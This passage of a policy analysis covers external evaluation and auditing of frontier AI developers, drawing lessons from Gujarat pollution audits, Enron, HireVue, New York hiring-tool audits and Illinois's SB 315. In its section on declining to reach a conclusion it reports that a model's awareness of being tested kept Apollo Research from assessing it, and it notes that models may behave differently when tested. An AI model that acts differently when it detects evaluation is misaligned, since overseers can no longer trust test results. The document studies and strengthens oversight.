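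The Forum's letter would limit redactions to a few critical interests, such as security, privacy and intellectual property. This might not have changed much in November, since intellectual property could reasonably include many of the research secrets that would help a company's rivals. The letter would also limit how long the redaction process takes, but not how long the redacted material stays secret. An expiry date would help, since details of how Anthropic did its research in October 2026 will probably be much less valuable to competitors in two years.

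### Reporting refused requests

An evaluator can also publish what it asked for and didn't get, as Transluce has promised to do in its OpenAI pilot. This makes it harder for a developer to narrow an investigation quietly. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* proposes contract terms that would settle access to systems, information and staff before the review begins, so that the developer can't restrict access when a finding becomes worrying. Apollo's public dispute with OpenAI shows the risk of a company announcing a project before the two sides have agreed on its scope.

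Transluce started its pilot only this month, so its promise is untested. A list of refusals also depends on what the evaluator asks for. If Transluce requested only what it expected OpenAI to approve, it could truthfully report that OpenAI had refused nothing, and readers might take this to mean that access was generous. The list will be more informative if Transluce also includes the access it needed to answer its question properly, whether or not it thought OpenAI would agree.

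### Saying what a clean result leaves open

UK AISI and METR regularly state the limits of reassuring results, as they did with GPT-5.6 Sol. These caveats are more useful when they include numbers. *What information should AI evaluators share?*, guidance from Canada's industry department (ISED), recommends confidence intervals for almost all evaluations. For instance, if a model gets 83 of 100 questions right, its score on similar questions could plausibly be between 74 and 89 per cent.

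The same reasoning applies to a perfect safety result. If a model does not misbehave in any of 100 independent runs, its true rate of misbehaviour could still be as high as about 3 per cent, because a model that misbehaved that often would pass all 100 about 5 per cent of the time. Over a million similar tasks, that rate would mean about 30,000 cases of misbehaviour. The calculation assumes that the model behaves the same way in tests as in ordinary use, so the true rate could be higher still if the model can tell it is being tested.

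Readers also need to know when a result stops applying. Staufer and colleagues suggest that evaluators name the changes that would make a result obsolete, such as substantial fine-tuning or use in a new setting. Similarly, in the Frontier Risk Report, METR limited its assessment to the period from 16 February to 16 March 2026 and warned that it expected the danger to grow within months. A reader who missed this caveat could still have quoted the report's reassuring conclusion that autumn without knowing it was out of date.

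### Declining to reach a conclusion

Sometimes an evaluator has to report that it can't tell. The closest case in 2026 was described in Igor Ivanov's post. Claude Opus 4.6's awareness that it was being tested kept Apollo Research from assessing it properly, and Apollo declined to judge the model because its good behaviour would have meant little. Apollo was not withdrawing in protest, since the obstacle was the model and not Anthropic's terms.

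A public refusal to draw a conclusion prevents a developer from presenting an uninformative test as a pass. In the earlier example, a reader who put the risk at 10 per cent before the test would usually leave it there after a refusal. But if dangerous models are twice as likely as harmless ones to be too aware of testing to be assessed properly, a refusal for that reason would raise the reader's estimate to about 18 per cent. Nobody knows whether they are, but it would be a mistake to treat a refusal as a finding that the model has no problem.

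METR has used partial versions of this safeguard. It rejected the time horizon it had measured for GPT-5.6 Sol, but still reached a conclusion about the model from other evidence. In its May 2026 review, METR declined to endorse Anthropic's reasoning about automated research. It criticised the staff survey's sample size, framing and level of detail in the questions, and cited earlier METR research on how hard it is to get well-calibrated answers to such surveys. A developer can't easily quote that review as support, but could still mention that METR carried one out.

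Withdrawing completely is harder for an evaluator that depends on access, but it could still do some of its work. METR lists 15 model evaluation reports since March 2023, of which 12 involved a partnership with the developer. The other three covered DeepSeek and Qwen models, whose weights anyone can download, and METR wrote them without the companies' involvement. An evaluator that refused OpenAI's terms could also test a model after its release. It would probably lose access to the model's raw reasoning and any information about use inside the company, but OpenAI would have no say over its report.

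### Correcting the developer

An evaluator that has seen private evidence can tell when a developer's public wording is misleading. METR did so in November with Anthropic's claim that AI had not yet doubled the speed of the company's research. Brinsa adds that Anthropic's private central estimate was a speedup of just under two times. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but allowed that the true figure could be above two. The public statement therefore matched Anthropic's best guess but left out most of its uncertainty.

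This is good evidence that an evaluator with deep access will correct a developer in public, even on a fairly subtle point. However, METR published its correction on 5 November, three months after Anthropic made the claim in August, which is a long delay when research may be moving twice as fast as before. METR could make the comparison only because Anthropic had shown it the private report and let it discuss the relevant figures.

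### What government institutes recommend

Nine countries and the EU belong to a network of government bodies that began as the International Network of AI Safety Institutes. Its current name is the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. UK AISI announced the network's first guidance for outside evaluators in July 2026. The network's *Best Practice* advises evaluators to define what they want to measure before they start, document each change they make to a test, and compare automatic grading with human judgement on a sample of answers.

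This is sensible advice for making tests more likely to catch real dangers, but it covers only automated tests. The network excludes attacks on safeguards, tests of agents, studies of how much a model helps human users, and tests of how a model tends to behave. It also excludes the interpretation of results, where much unearned credit arises.

ISED's guidance, part of a series by the network's members, deals with interpretation more directly. It recommends that evaluators state the test's purpose and method, the model's exact version and settings, the uncertainty and any conflicts of interest. Unlike AEF-1 and audit cards, it doesn't specifically cover how much time and access the evaluators had. It also doesn't cover whether the developer could edit the report, so an evaluator could follow it closely without mentioning a developer's veto.

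The Canadian guidance is more detailed about what evaluators should keep secret. It recommends withholding dangerous test material, instructions for getting past safeguards, and questions that could end up in a later model's training data, though evaluators can share some of this privately with governments or the developer. The reasons for secrecy are safety and the validity of the test, not protecting a company from competitors. By this standard, Anthropic's redactions in November would need a different justification.

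### Do the caveats reach readers?

One objection is that these safeguards mostly improve documents that few people read. If one reader in ten sees a caveat and puts the risk at 8.2 per cent, while the others assume 2.2 per cent, the average estimate is only 2.8 per cent. The developer controls its own announcement and journalists have limited space, so both may leave the caveat out.

Coverage of METR's November assessment gives the objection some support. AP's short summary reported that Anthropic was developing AI about twice as quickly as a year earlier, without mentioning that Anthropic had redacted much of the evidence. But Walker (2026), on the smaller news site Radar Digital, put the restriction in the headline, *Anthropic models advance 1.9 times faster in tests, but company restricts study evidence*. METR had put this caveat at the top of its post, and the headline shows that a prominent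 caveat can get through, though two examples are too few to show how common either kind of coverage is.

Caveats can also reach people through critics. Bak-Coleman's example of an assessor discussing a job with Anthropic and the commenter's point about METR's dependence on its relationships both came from what METR itself disclosed. Disclosure should work this way, but a frank evaluator can then attract more criticism than a secretive one. Readers who want evaluators to keep disclosing such things should be at least as suspicious of reports that disclose nothing.

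Evaluators could do more to get their caveats into the developer's documents. Staufer and colleagues point out that the information in an audit card can go straight into a system card, where a customer is more likely to see it. Evaluators could also ask to check the developer's summary of their work before the developer publishes it. METR gave the companies in its Frontier Risk Report a week to look at its draft, and they could do the same for METR when they write about its findings.

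## What do audits in other fields show about false assurance and its remedies?

Evaluators can publish the terms they work under, but they can't decide on their own who hires them or what happens after an unfavorable report. Audits have given false assurance in pollution control, accounting, hiring and forensic science. In one case, a regulator helped run a large experiment on how to fix the audits.

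### Pollution auditors in Gujarat

Since 1996, heavily polluting plants in the Indian state of Gujarat have had to submit a yearly audit. Under the original system, each plant hired and paid its own auditor, who visited three times a year, measured pollutants in the wastewater and chimney gases, and sent the readings to the plant and the state regulator. The rules looked strict. The regulator recertified auditing teams every two years and could strike off an auditor for inaccurate reports, and no firm could audit the same plant for more than three years in a row.

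Hardly anyone trusted the pollution audits studied in *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013). Plants paid an average of about 24,000 rupees for an audit, but a proper one cost roughly 40,000 at a textile plant, the most common kind in the sample, so many auditors were presumably not taking all the measurements. The regulator thought the reports too inaccurate to use, and plants went to court to abolish the audit requirement, arguing that the regulator did nothing with the reports.

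The researchers and the regulator then changed the system for a random half of 473 plants in 2009 and 2010:

- The researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random.
- A central pool paid the auditor a flat 45,000 rupees, enough to cover the work and leave a modest profit.
- Engineering colleges made unannounced visits to repeat a random 20 per cent of the readings.
- In the second year, auditors' pay depended on how closely their readings matched the colleges' readings.

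The other plants kept the old system. Near the end of the second year, the colleges repeated readings at a sample of plants in both groups so the researchers could compare the auditors' reports with the plants' actual emissions.

Under the old system, auditors reported that 93 per cent of plants met the limit for airborne particles, and put 73 per cent of plants just below it. The colleges found 59 per cent over the limit. The reform didn't end false reporting, but across all pollutants it cut false reports of compliance by about 80 per cent. From the published figures one can work out roughly how good each system was at catching violations, which is the *s* of the earlier calculations:

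| | Old system | Reformed system |
|---|---|---|
| Readings really over the limit | 44.3% | 38.5% |
| Readings falsely reported as within it | 28.8% | 5.4% |
| Share of violations the audit caught (*s*) | 0.35 | 0.86 |
| Chance that a "compliant" reading was really a violation | 34% | 8% |

The bottom two rows treat the colleges' readings as the truth and assume that auditors never reported a violation where there was none.

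Some audit firms worked under both systems at once, and they reported more pollution at the plants assigned to them than at the plants that had hired them. The improvement therefore can't come only from more honest firms joining the reform. An auditor's honesty evidently depends a good deal on who is paying and who might check, which matters for the arguments about METR's or Apollo Research's integrity.

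Pollution fell too, by 0.21 standard deviations on average. J-PAL's *Strengthening third-party audits to reduce pollution* reports a reduction of 28 per cent. The 0.21 figure depends partly on a few very dirty plants in the comparison group, and capping the most extreme readings reduces it to between 0.11 and 0.14.

Nearly all of the reduction came from the worst polluters, and the share of readings within the limits barely changed. This is probably because plants cleaned up where an honest report was likely to bring a penalty. The regulator threatened closure or cut off the plant's power in over 70 per cent of cases when a reading was more than ten times the limit, but in under 10 per cent when it was less than 1.5 times the limit.

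The experiment tested the four changes together, so it can't show how much each contributed. Reported pollution jumped when auditors began to be paid for accuracy, which suggests that the incentive helped, but the researchers didn't randomise the timing. They argue that the changes depend on one another, because a central fund does little if the plant can still choose a lenient auditor, and random assignment does little if the fee doesn't cover the measurements.

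According to 3ie (2019), a funder of research on development programmes, the regulator approved the new rules in 2012 and put them into effect in January 2015. Software now assigns auditors across the state, so neither the auditors nor the regulator can influence who audits whom. The experiment lasted only two years, and Duflo and colleagues warned that the people doing the rechecks might eventually collude with the auditors.

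Frontier AI evaluators need future access from the company, much as auditors under the old Gujarat system needed future business from their clients. The Gujarat remedy would be harder to apply to AI. Gujarat had numerical limits on particles, and a college could repeat a reading within a couple of weeks using the same equipment. AI evaluators have no agreed limits, and a second team might need weeks with a model that the developer has since replaced. Gujarat also had 42 audit firms in the first year of the experiment, while random assignment among a handful of AI evaluators with different specialities would often pick the wrong one. Duflo and colleagues suggest longer assignments when an auditor first has to learn a client's books. Such assignments would also suit evaluators who work inside a developer.

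### Arthur Andersen and Enron

The accounting firm Arthur Andersen audited the energy company Enron, which collapsed in 2001 after years of hiding debts and inflating profits. Enron chose and paid Andersen, and also bought consulting from it. *Frontier AI Auditing* puts the fees at $27 million for consulting and $25 million for auditing. Andersen could therefore end up auditing work it had helped design. It also rewarded its staff for keeping clients happy.

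To protect auditors, some fields limit the share of an auditor's income that can come from one client, typically to 10 or 15 per cent. Such a limit wouldn't have helped with Enron, which provided less than 1 per cent of the roughly $9 billion Andersen took in worldwide each year. The partners who handled the Enron account had much more to lose than the firm did if Enron left.

In 2002 Congress restricted the consulting that auditors may sell to the companies they audit, and set up a board to inspect auditors. Congress let companies keep choosing and paying their auditors. Three former heads of the Securities and Exchange Commission had argued for making companies change auditors regularly, but Congress didn't require this. The board's inspectors have since complained repeatedly about box-ticking audits that could miss serious problems.

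The danger of auditing one's own work is the lesson that applies best to frontier AI. Goodfire would be doing this if it vouched for a model it had helped OpenAI debug. The rest of the comparison is less close. Accountants had detailed rules, so investigators could show where Enron's accounts broke them. Enron's managers were also deliberately deceiving people, whereas most complaints about outside AI testing concern honest tests that are too weak.

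### Two narrow audits of hiring software

HireVue sells software that assesses job applicants from recorded video interviews. In 2020 it paid for an audit by the firm of Cathy O'Neil, a mathematician well known for her criticism of harmful algorithms. The audit covered one use of the product, ready-made assessments for people early in their careers. In January 2021 HireVue announced that the audit had found its assessments worked as advertised on fairness and bias. Alex Engler, then at Brookings, read the audit and argued that it didn't support such a broad conclusion. The audit hadn't examined the products that had drawn most of the criticism, including HireVue's analysis of applicants' faces.

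HireVue chose the auditor, paid for the work and wrote the announcement. Of the cases here, this is the closest to a system card that mentions "external testing" without giving the scope. The announcement would have been just as misleading if the auditor, O'Neil's firm, had done its narrow job perfectly. Assigning the auditor at random wouldn't have fixed that, but giving the auditor the right to approve the company's summary might have.

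New York City began enforcing Local Law 144 in July 2023. Under the law, an employer may use an automated tool to make or substantially assist hiring or promotion decisions only if an independent auditor has tested the tool for bias within the past year. The employer must also publish a summary of the audit and notify applicants. The employer or the software company chooses and pays the auditor.

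Lucas Wright and colleagues report in *Null Compliance* (2024) that student investigators checked 391 employers and found 18 audit reports and 13 notices to applicants. The 373 employers without an audit report didn't necessarily break the law, because some may not use such tools. Employers also largely decide for themselves whether a tool "substantially" assists a decision, so someone who finds no audit on an employer's website can't tell whether the employer has no tool, a tool it considers exempt, or a tool it should have had audited.

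The audits that do exist can be very narrow. The auditor mainly has to compare how often the tool selects people of different sexes and ethnic groups. Suppose it selects 40 per cent of men and 24 per cent of women. The auditor divides the women's rate by the men's and reports a ratio of 0.6. Once the employer publishes that ratio, it has complied, because the law sets no minimum. The auditor doesn't have to check for differences by age or disability, or whether the tool picks good workers. *Compliant But Unsatisfactory* (2026), by Jin, Asemota and colleagues, reviews research that similarly concludes that an audit can meet the law's requirements and still be an incomplete test of bias.

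Regulators of frontier AI won't have much trouble finding the companies they need to check, since there are so few. The lack of a pass mark is a more relevant warning, because a law can require an audit, and auditors can complete it, without any rule on how bad a result must be before someone has to act.

### DNA software that met the standard

Forensic laboratories use probabilistic genotyping software to estimate how strongly a DNA sample, often a mixture from several people, points to a suspect. A lab has to test the software before using it in casework, and a 2020 standard, ASB 018, sets requirements for the tests. Jin and colleagues call these tests audits, although the lab runs them itself and nobody outside it picks or pays an auditor.

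They studied five published reports and judged that all five could count as compliant. Yet the reports fell short of the standard's aims at every stage, from choosing what to test to communicating the results. The standard's developers wanted labs to restrict the software's use where tests had shown that it failed, for example on mixtures from too many people. The labs set no such restrictions and avoided describing errors as failures. They also left out details that an outsider would need to check their claims. The reports could still comply because the standard often requires a lab only to "address" or "consider" a subject, which can take little or no testing.

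Such restrictions matter in court, where judges in two federal cases excluded the software's results because the samples fell outside the range the lab had shown it could handle. In another federal case, the judge counted compliance with the standard in the software's favour. If tests this limited can meet the standard, a judge may treat a weak result as reliable because the lab followed it.

The study covers only five reports, and other researchers might have read the standard's requirements more strictly. It is still a useful warning for frontier AI, where the voluntary AEF-1 standard is similarly vague about time and computing.

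### Who would choose and pay the auditors of frontier AI?

*Frontier AI Auditing*, whose authors include staff of METR, Apollo Research and Transluce, proposes four AI Assurance Levels (AALs) so that readers can tell how much assurance an audit provides. Its cost estimates are very uncertain.

| Level | Typical length and access | Estimated cost | What a clean result can't rule out |
|---|---|---|---|
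| AAL-1 | weeks to a few months; model outputs, several versions, some documents | $300,000 to $600,000 | gaps between documents and practice, or any deliberate concealment |
| AAL-2 | months; some internals, logs, staff interviews | $1 million or more | problems in areas the auditors didn't sample, or sophisticated fraud |
| AAL-3 | several years; full internals and authority to examine anything | several million dollars a year | extremely sophisticated deception |
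| AAL-4 | continuous; also hardware checks and short-notice inspections | several million dollars a year | methods of evasion that the designers had never thought of |

The proposal treats AAL-1 as the highest level audits had reached in practice by January 2026. It recommends AAL-1 as the minimum for frontier AI and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the leading companies. A label like this could have helped with HireVue, because informed readers who saw a company advertise an "AAL-1 audit" would know that the auditors had largely relied on the company's own claims.

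The levels are weaker on who pays the auditor. The money must come from someone other than the company only at AAL-3 and above, and the authors consider AAL-3 very difficult at present. At the levels auditors could reach soon, the developer can still choose and pay them, with standard contract terms to discourage it from shopping around. This order seems backwards, because AAL-3 needs new technology and years of access, while paying auditors from a central fund needs neither. Gujarat did it with a payment list and a random draw. The authors call for urgent research on other ways to pay, and wanted progress by the end of 2026.

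One option they list is a pooled fund, in which developers would pay a levy and a regulator or independent body would use the money to pay auditors. They also mention insurers and large business customers as possible payers, since both lose money if an audit is wrong. They don't recommend any one funding model because the evidence is thin; the Gujarat experiment is one of the few tests they can cite. Cost shouldn't be the obstacle, since a $1 million audit would take 0.2 per cent of the revenue of a developer that earned $500 million a year.

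Who controls the fund matters more. If an industry body collected the levy and let each developer pick its auditor, the auditor would still have to please the developer to get the next job. METR depends on developers for access rather than money, so its nearest equivalent to Gujarat's central pool would be a right of access that the developer couldn't withdraw after a bad report.

Illinois has gone furthest in requiring AI audits by law. Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026) says the state's law broadly follows those of California and New York but adds a compulsory independent audit. DLA Piper (2026) calls it the only American AI law with a third-party audit requirement, but New York City also has a law with one. A draft bill in Congress also raises the idea of independent audits.

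From 2028, Illinois's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (SB 315) requires frontier developers with annual revenue above $500 million to hire an auditor every year. The developer chooses the auditor and can pay it, as long as the payment doesn't depend on the result and neither has a financial interest in the other. In how auditors are assigned and paid, the Act is therefore much closer to Gujarat's old system than to the reformed one. The Act doesn't define "financial interest", so it is unclear whether an auditor could also sell the developer consulting, as Andersen did. It also sets no waiting period before an auditor can take a job with a company it has audited.

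The EU relies mostly on its Code of Practice for general-purpose AI. Companies that sign agree to independent external evaluations, including after a model's release, if they can find qualified evaluators. The company finds the evaluator and would normally pay any fee. Signing is voluntary, but it helps a company show that it complies with the EU's AI Act. Meta and the Chinese developers had not signed as of January 2026.

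The AI Act also lets the European Commission evaluate a model itself or appoint independent experts to do so, without the developer choosing the evaluators. No state body has this power under SB 315, and it is the closest that current law comes to Gujarat's random assignment. But the Commission decides when to use it, so developers will probably still choose the evaluators for most outside evaluations in Europe.

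### Rechecks, publication and penalties

Whoever chooses the auditor, somebody still has to find out whether the audit was any good and do something about a bad result. The proposals and laws compare as follows:

| Scheme | Who picks the auditor | Who pays | Who checks the auditor's work | What follows a bad finding |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1 and AAL-2 | normally the developer | usually the developer or donors | an inspection board, if governments create one | depends on the law or contract behind the audit |
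| AAL-3 and AAL-4 | not settled; AAL-4 requires independent selection | someone other than the developer | an oversight body that sees full reports | the same |
| Pooled fund | depends on the design | developers, through a levy | depends on the design | depends on the design |
| SB 315 | the developer | the developer | nobody in particular | possible fines |
| EU Code of Practice | the developer | normally the developer | the Commission can question the company | possible action under the AI Act |
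| Commission's own evaluation | the Commission | presumably the Commission | the Commission | fines, or limits on the model |

SB 315 has no equivalent of Gujarat's rechecks, because it assigns nobody to repeat an auditor's work. It does require the lead auditor to sign the report and describe the methods, the evidence and any conflicts of interest, which would help anyone who wanted to repeat the work. *Frontier AI Auditing* recommends a board that could inspect auditors and revoke their accreditation, modelled on the one Congress created after Enron. To recheck an AI audit, a second team could repeat a random tenth of the first team's tests on the same version of the model. Developers would have to keep that version and the auditors' settings available.

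SB 315 provides for better publication than in the HireVue case, but it does not guarantee that the state will see the full audit report. Within 30 days of receiving the report, the developer must publish it with a summary, so readers can compare the summary with the auditor's own words. The developer may redact trade secrets and anything that could harm security or public safety, but it must explain the redactions as far as it safely can. It sends the state the same redacted version, and DLA Piper points out that no state body has an explicit right to see the full report. In Gujarat, by contrast, the regulator got every reading, and pollution fell because plants expected the regulator to act on them.

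An Illinois audit could still lead to a penalty. A developer violates the Act if it breaks its own safety framework, and an auditor must describe any material departures from the Act's requirements. The state's attorney general could then seek up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. A developer just above the revenue threshold could pay the first fine with less than a day's revenue, and nothing in the Act makes it delay or withdraw a model after a bad audit. The EU has stronger powers. The Commission can fine the provider of a general-purpose model up to 3 per cent of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, and can require it to restrict the model or take it off the market.

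The Gujarat plants reduced pollution mainly where they faced serious penalties, so the size of the penalty could matter as much as the quality of the audit. The Belfer Center's search for companies' responses to outside findings also suggests this. A developer that faces no consequences for ignoring one evaluator may well ignore the next.

### The case against making audits compulsory too early

Critics can accept all of this and still oppose laws like SB 315 for now. They argue that if nobody knows what a good audit looks like, a law that requires one will produce empty audits and give them official status. *Frontier AI Auditing* concedes part of this point, saying that no universally accepted or sufficiently detailed criteria for auditing frontier AI exist yet. SB 315 nonetheless requires auditors to follow "generally accepted auditing standards and best practices". Accountants have such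 standards for financial statements, but the Act neither names a standard for the safety of frontier models nor appoints anyone to write one.

The danger is greater because SB 315 audits check whether the developer has met the Act's requirements, many of which concern a framework the developer writes for itself. The framework must describe how the developer "approaches" ten subjects, such as dangerous capabilities and the use of outside assessors. Suppose a developer promises to consider outside testing before each major release, and its staff meet, consider it and decide against it. The auditor reads the minutes and truthfully reports that the developer kept its promise. The developer then truthfully announces that it has passed an independent audit required by law, although nobody outside has tested the model. ASB 018 failed in much the same way, and a judge was prepared to rely on it.

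An official audit could also affect a company's legal position. SB 315 bans misleading statements about risk but exempts those made in good faith that were reasonable in the circumstances, and a clean audit could help a company argue that its reassurances were reasonable. SB 315 doesn't protect companies that pass an audit from other laws.

Waiting for a mature standard also has drawbacks. Auditors learn by auditing, and developers have little reason to pay for demanding audits if their competitors don't. *Frontier AI Auditing* notes that in product safety, laws have often been necessary to get every manufacturer to take part, and that enough demand eventually produced competent testing laboratories.

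A mature standard isn't sufficient either. Aviation had long-established safety rules when two Boeing 737 MAXs crashed in 2018 and 2019, killing 346 people. The American regulator had let Boeing certify 96 per cent of the aircraft's parts itself, and 39 per cent of the Boeing employees who were supposed to represent the regulator said they felt undue pressure from management.

Gujarat's history supports both sides. The state made audits compulsory in 1996 and then received unreliable reports for 13 years, which is what the critics fear. But because of the mandate, there were already auditors to assign, plants to audit and a regulator with powers to use when the researchers arrived. The reform needed someone to repeat the readings and show how many were false, not a new pollution standard. The researchers tentatively estimated that the reform cost about $1,300 per plant and brought benefits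 of about $7,300.

The objection is strongest against a mandate without rechecks, because nobody would find out if the audits were empty. Illinois could still add rechecks before 2028, or pay for a second team to repeat part of the first year's audits. The Act requires the state's emergency management agency to report every year from January 2029 and recommend any changes to the law. As things stand, the agency will have to judge the first audits largely from the redacted copies.
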